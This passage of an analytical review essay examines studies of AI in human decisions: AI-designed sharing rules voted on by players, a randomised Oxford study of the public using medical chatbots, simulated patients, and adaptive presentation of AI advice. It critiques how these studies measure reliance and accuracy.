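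*Designing Behavioral Profiles for Language Model Simulation of Out-of-Distribution Human Behavior* (2026) addresses this harder problem with language models. It builds 3,691 profiles of people from 366 games that pose a similar investment problem but differ in design features such as group size, communication and whether players can punish one another. A language model then uses these profiles to simulate people in games with new designs.

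### Whether votes are the right goal

Koster and colleagues call their method "Democratic AI". Sætra and colleagues (2022), in *Avoid diluting democracy by algorithms*, object that it is "essentially experimental economics coupled with machine learning". Koster's team had already described the method in the original paper as a way to discover policies, and had written that elected people should still decide whether to adopt them. That is a reasonable defence of the research, but it doesn't justify the name, because players could choose between two finished rules but couldn't propose, argue about or amend one.

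A majority can also vote for a rule that mistreats a minority. The researchers acknowledge this risk and suggest building protections into the AI's goal. In their game, the poorer majority had a reason to treat the richer player well, because it needed that player's coins. A minority with little to offer would not have this protection. The AI's rule gives almost nothing to people who contribute less than half their coins, and nobody in the game was unable to contribute.

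People may not need an AI to find a rule of this kind. In *Participation Costs Narrow Democratic Cooperation* (Salahshour, Shabani and colleagues, 2026), groups of five voted in every round on how to divide a shared fund. When voting was free, people contributed an average of 7.0 out of 10 units, compared with 3.9 in groups that always shared equally. Most people voted to reward those who contributed at least the average. When a vote cost 3 units, people abstained 40% of the time and contributions averaged 5.1. But everyone started each round with the same amount, so the experiment doesn't show how a poorer majority would treat a richer player.

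Maximising earnings avoids the problem of majority rule, but players in the common-pool game preferred the formula even though the AI earned them more. Designers still have to decide how much weight to give equality and clarity.

### Small stakes, short games and hidden rules

Participants played for small amounts of real money. The voting study paid up to £8 for 20 to 30 minutes, and the common-pool study paid an average of about £15 an hour. Real payments make careless answers less likely, but they don't reproduce the consequences of losing an income. In the game, five rounds without an allocation cost a player a small part of a bonus. If each round were a fishing season, five seasons without an allocation could ruin a family before the AI made its generous offer.

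Short games may also fail to reveal ways to exploit a rule. When a full common pool is shared equally, a cooperative player keeps about 14 of their 50 units. Someone who keeps all 50 gains about 36 more in that round but loses about 14 for each round of exclusion. If the AI lets them back after one or two rounds, they still gain overall, not counting the damage to the pool. Tacchetti and colleagues warn that such rules are not guaranteed to withstand people who try to manipulate them, or who behave strategically while the AI is still learning.

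To test the effect of longer experience, Koster and colleagues had 80 groups play three games in a row, half under the second AI and half under the proportional rule. Earnings rose from the first game to the third under the AI and fell under the proportional rule, so people hadn't learned to exploit the AI within three games. The simulations predicted that games under the first AI would last 271 rounds on average if allowed to continue, but this is untested because the human games ended after at most 40 rounds.

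Participants in the voting study weren't given a description of the rules or told that one of the referees was an AI. They saw everyone's contributions and payouts after each round and had ten rounds to work out the pattern. They rated the AI's rule as more transparent and predictable than equal sharing, the simplest possible rule, so these ratings probably don't measure understanding. The votes show which rule people liked after using it, and they might have voted differently after reading a description.

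The later common-pool experiments partly address this objection, because the formula worked well when people had read how it operated. A developer can announce such a rule in advance, and people can check whether the system follows it, which they can't do with a neural network described only by its goal.

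## Medical chatbots used by the public

No one can explain a medical chatbot's policy to users in a few sentences, the way Koster's team could explain their sharing formula to players. The chatbot is committed only in the looser sense that its policy stays the same while people use it. How much it helps depends on what people tell it and what they do with the answer.

### Ten scenarios and 1,298 people

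Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested this at Oxford in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, a randomised study of large language models (LLMs), the type of AI behind chatbots. They released a preprint in April 2025, and *Nature Medicine* published the study in February 2026.

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about common conditions. In one, a 20-year-old student suddenly gets a very severe headache at the cinema. Participants imagined being the patient and chose one of five levels of care, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. They also named the medical conditions behind their choice. The three doctors had agreed on the right level of care for each scenario. Four other doctors listed the relevant conditions, and a participant's answer counted as correct if it named at least one.

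The 1,298 participants were UK adults who took part between August and October 2024. One group used GPT-4o, another used Llama 3, and a third used Command R+, which searches the internet before answering. A control group used whatever they normally would at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted site such as the National Health Service's. Each group gave 600 answers. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

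| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ | Control group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% | – |
| Relevant condition comes up in a person's chat | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% | – |
| Relevant conditions in a person's final answer (average, 95% interval) | 0.42–0.54 | 0.39–0.50 | 0.34–0.43 | 0.55–0.67 |
| Model alone picks the right level of care | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% | – |

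People using a chatbot named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases. The control group's odds of doing so were 1.76 times as high, which implies a rate of up to about 48%. About 43% of all answers identified the right level of care, with no significant difference between the control group and any chatbot group. Guessing would have been right 20% of the time. People in every group tended to underestimate how serious their condition was.

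The gap between 95% for the models and under 35% for their users may exaggerate the problem. Wrong conditions carried no penalty, so a longer list had a better chance of including a right one, and people named only 1.33 conditions on average. The level of care is a fairer comparison because each answer had to give exactly one. On that measure, GPT-4o on its own outscored its users by about 20 percentage points, while Llama 3's lead was not statistically significant.

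### Where the right answers got lost

On average across the three models, a relevant condition came up in about 69% of conversations, compared with 95% of the models' answers to the full scenarios. Some of the loss therefore happened before the chatbot had made a useful suggestion. A larger loss happened afterwards, since users' final answers contained a relevant condition at most half as often as the conversations did.

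To see what went wrong, Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the first message left out important information, and the user mentioned more symptoms later in only 7 of those. Someone with gallstones, for example, didn't say where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came.

Two users described the student's headache to GPT-4o in nearly the same words. The chatbot told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. Bean and colleagues treat this as an extreme case of inconsistency, but only the second user had mentioned that the headache came on suddenly. Sudden onset is an important warning sign of bleeding around the brain, the condition in this scenario, and a doctor would have asked about it. The first user couldn't be expected to know that it mattered, so a chatbot that answers without asking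 is committed to a policy that works only for well-informed patients.

The chatbots also misinterpreted what people told them. Two focused on a single unimportant term in the user's message, such as "Saudi Arabia". Two others first gave a correct answer, then added wrong ones when the user gave more details. In one conversation, the chatbot recommended both a partial US phone number and Australia's emergency number. Some users recovered from such mistakes, including one with a kidney stone who steered Llama 3 back to the right diagnosis.

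When a chatbot did mention a relevant condition, users had trouble recognising it. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Of the conditions users listed in their final answers, 38.7% were correct, only slightly better than picking from the chatbot's suggestions at random. Two users seem to have judged the advice partly by how human or confident the chatbot sounded.

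A list of possibilities is useful to a doctor, who can tell which one fits. For someone who can't, the chatbot needs to explain how to tell them apart or say which is most likely. This problem is hard to describe with a single adherence level, as in Dieckow and Murena's model, because a person can follow one of the chatbot's suggestions faithfully and still be wrong.

The University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) blames the chatbots' "tendency to provide inaccurate and inconsistent information". That is only part of the explanation, because many users passed over a correct suggestion. Medical training may not solve the problem. Bean and colleagues cite a study in which radiologists read chest X-rays no better with AI than without it, and another in which an LLM improved physicians' diagnoses only marginally. In both studies, the AI did better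 alone than the doctors did with its help.

### Exams and simulated patients

Developers often test medical chatbots on exam questions before release. Bean and colleagues scored the three models on 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a set based on medical licensing exams. The models usually passed, but their scores were largely unrelated to how well people did when using them. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions about a condition while fewer than 20% of its users gave the right answer. An exam question supplies the relevant symptoms and asks for one answer, so it leaves out both steps where the Oxford participants had trouble.

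Simulated patients did much better than real people, even though they had to describe their symptoms and interpret the reply, which seems to make the test more realistic. The researchers told GPT-4o to play a patient with no medical knowledge, gave it a scenario and let it consult each of the three chatbots, for a total of 300 conversations. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time and chose the right level of care 57.3% of the time.

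The simulated patients also varied far less than people did. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right level of care or none did. Their scores also didn't reliably predict which scenarios people would find hard. With GPT-4o as the chatbot, when simulated patients scored 10 points higher on a scenario for level of care, people scored about 3 points higher. The link was no stronger for the other two chatbots, and there was no link for naming conditions. With only ten scenarios per model, the study can't rule out a weak link, but a developer would need a much stronger one to use simulated patients instead of testing with people.

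The simulated partners in Overcooked failed in a similar way, since agents could rank differently when paired with them than when paired with people. However, Bean and colleagues tested only one simulator with one set of instructions. A simulator trained on real patients' messages might leave out symptoms more as people do. It would also have to reproduce how people choose among the chatbot's suggestions, and researchers would still need human results to check it against.

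### What a better model could fix

The three models were widely used in 2024, but the best current ones are far more capable. Bean and colleagues expected newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks but said it was unclear whether people would do better with them. When given the full scenario, the old models already named a relevant condition in 95% of cases, so more medical knowledge could add little there. They were right about the level of care only 56% of the time, and a better model could raise that figure considerably.

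A newer model could also ask better questions and give clearer advice, but higher exam scores or better results on complete scenarios would not show that it does. The Oxford study is therefore weak evidence about how well people do with today's chatbots, but much stronger evidence that developers need to test chatbots with people.

### People who accept wrong advice

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines under-reliance as rejecting correct advice and over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice. The Oxford participants probably did both, since they missed many correct suggestions and most of the conditions they named were wrong.

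Over-reliance may be more common outside studies like the Oxford one, where participants had to use the chatbot they were given. In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025), people who could choose whether to get AI advice copied it word for word twice as often as people in a second study who had to receive it. People who decide to ask may be more inclined to hand over the whole task.

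One remedy is to give people less help when that help is likely to mislead them. In *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) built a program that decides how an AI should present its advice to each person. A journal has since published the work, according to a 2026 announcement from Harvard's engineering school.

Participants chose the better of two sets of exercises for an imaginary person. In one question, Daniel wants to become more flexible and lose weight. One set includes pilates and yoga, and the other includes running and rope skipping. For each question, the program could offer no help, a recommendation with an explanation, an explanation alone, or a button that revealed the recommendation and explanation. The AI recommended the wrong set in more than a quarter of the questions and gave true but unhelpful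 reasons for those recommendations.

The researchers first collected answers from 142 people who received the four kinds of help more or less at random. They sorted the questions into 64 situations, according to the topic, whether the AI was right, how much the person knew at the start, how well they had done on that topic so far, and whether they scored high or low on "need for cognition", which measures how much someone enjoys thinking. The program then used Q-learning, a standard method that repeatedly updates the value Q of giving help a in situation s:

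$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow Q(s,a)+\alpha\bigl[r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')-Q(s,a)\bigr]$$

Here α sets the size of each update, r is the reward and γ is the discount factor. To maximise accuracy, the researchers set r to 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and set γ to 0 so that only the current answer counted. Q is then, in effect, the share of correct answers people gave with each kind of help, and the program picks the kind with the highest share. The data averaged only about 13 answers for each combination of situation and help, so many choices must have been uncertain.

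### Two experiments with adaptive help

New participants then used either this program or a standard one that always gave a recommendation and an explanation. The first experiment had 316 participants and the second had 964, including those assigned to other versions. The table shows the share of correct answers.

| | Experiment 1, high need for cognition | Experiment 1, low | Experiment 2, high | Experiment 2, low |
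|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive help | 75% | 70% | 75% | 77% |
| Always recommendation and explanation | 67% | 65% | 69% | 67% |
| AI's recommendations alone | 71% | 71% | 73% | 73% |

Adaptive help did significantly better than standard help in all four comparisons. In the second experiment, it also did better than explanations alone and a random mix of the four kinds of help. People with adaptive help did significantly better than the AI alone in two of the four groups.

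However, in these experiments the researchers gave the program a record of which AI recommendations were wrong, although Harvard SEAS describes it as taking account of the AI's confidence. Buçinca and colleagues acknowledge that this setup is unrealistic. With only two options, a system with this information could always recommend the correct one.

The program mostly used this knowledge to withhold bad advice. When the AI was wrong, the program usually offered no help to people with a high need for cognition, who had pressed the button 52% of the time in the first round of data collection. It gave the others either no help or the button, which had nearly the same effect because they had pressed it only 21% of the time.

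Withholding bad advice could account for most of the gain. In the first experiment, people who saw a wrong recommendation with an explanation answered correctly 37% of the time. People with a high need for cognition got about 59% right without help. Hiding the recommendation would therefore add roughly 22 points on the 29% of questions where the AI was wrong, or about 6 points overall, compared with actual gains of 8 and 5 points.

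A real system would have to act on its own uncertainty. From the same figures, people with a high need for cognition were right about 79% of the time when the standard program gave them correct advice, so hiding correct advice loses about 20 points. If q is the chance that the recommendation is wrong, withholding it helps when

$$0.22\,q>0.20\,(1-q)$$

which means when q is above about 48%. But if q is above 50%, the AI should recommend the other option. With realistic estimates of its own accuracy, the program would therefore almost never have a reason to withhold advice in this task. It would have more scope in a task with five options, where even the best guess can be more likely wrong than right.

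The experiments don't show that adaptive help made people better at spotting bad advice. Buçinca and colleagues measured over-reliance as the share of questions people got wrong when the AI was wrong, counting only questions where some help was available. In the first experiment, over-reliance was 58% with the button, 63% with a recommendation and explanation, and 72% with an explanation alone. The last figure surprised the researchers, who had expected people to think harder without a recommendation. Some participants may have read a favourable remark about one set of exercises as a recommendation.

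Thinking harder may not protect people from plausible mistakes. In the second experiment, people with a low need for cognition who saw only explanations later got 66% of questions right on their own, compared with 58% for those who had always seen recommendations too. But they accepted significantly more wrong advice while the AI was helping them. In the first experiment, but not the second, a version of the program designed to maximise learning helped people with a low need for cognition learn more than the accuracy version did.

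### Modelling the user or changing the interface

Buçinca and colleagues use a model of the user to decide what to show. *Learning Personalized Decision Support Policies* proposes a similar system, Modiste, which starts with no information about a person and learns which form of support suits them. Modiste does not need a questionnaire to sort people in advance, but it has to learn from each person's decisions, and someone with sudden chest pain may consult a chatbot only once.

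Another approach is to change the interface to make it easier for everyone to respond well. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested displays that broke an AI's overall advice down by type of input, added explanations, or did both. The share of cases in which people followed correct advice or overrode wrong advice rose from 61.8% with the overall advice alone to 66.9% with both additions. But the AI was right 75% of the time, so people would have done better by always following its advice.

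The richer displays changed how often people followed the AI but didn't help them tell good advice from bad. Across all displays, people overrode about 28% of correct advice and 39% of wrong advice. An interface that persuades people to follow more advice looks successful if the AI is usually right, but would do harm if the AI were usually wrong.

*Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) cites earlier research in which explanations kept people from blindly accepting advice only if the explanations made checking the advice easier or more worthwhile than trusting it. For example, a chatbot could tell someone with a headache which symptoms would point to an emergency, so they can compare those with their own. A general explanation of why the chatbot suspects a migraine would give them less to check.

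An interface can also remove bad options. In *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2026) used AI to limit the actions people could choose from. A medical chatbot could similarly rule out staying at home after a sudden severe headache, which would protect users who can't interpret a diagnosis. But if it wrongly ruled out calling an ambulance, a user who knew better would have to ignore the chatbot.

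Adaptive help raised accuracy by 5 to 10 points over standard help, but only when the program knew which advice was wrong. The richer displays raised it by about 5 points without that knowledge. The tasks differed too much for a direct comparison, and neither required people to work out what to tell the AI, which was the first difficulty in the Oxford study. Researchers could test whether help reduces that difficulty by giving the Oxford scenarios to people using two versions of one current model: the ordinary chatbot, and one that asks when the symptoms began, where the pain is and how bad it is before recommending a single level of care.
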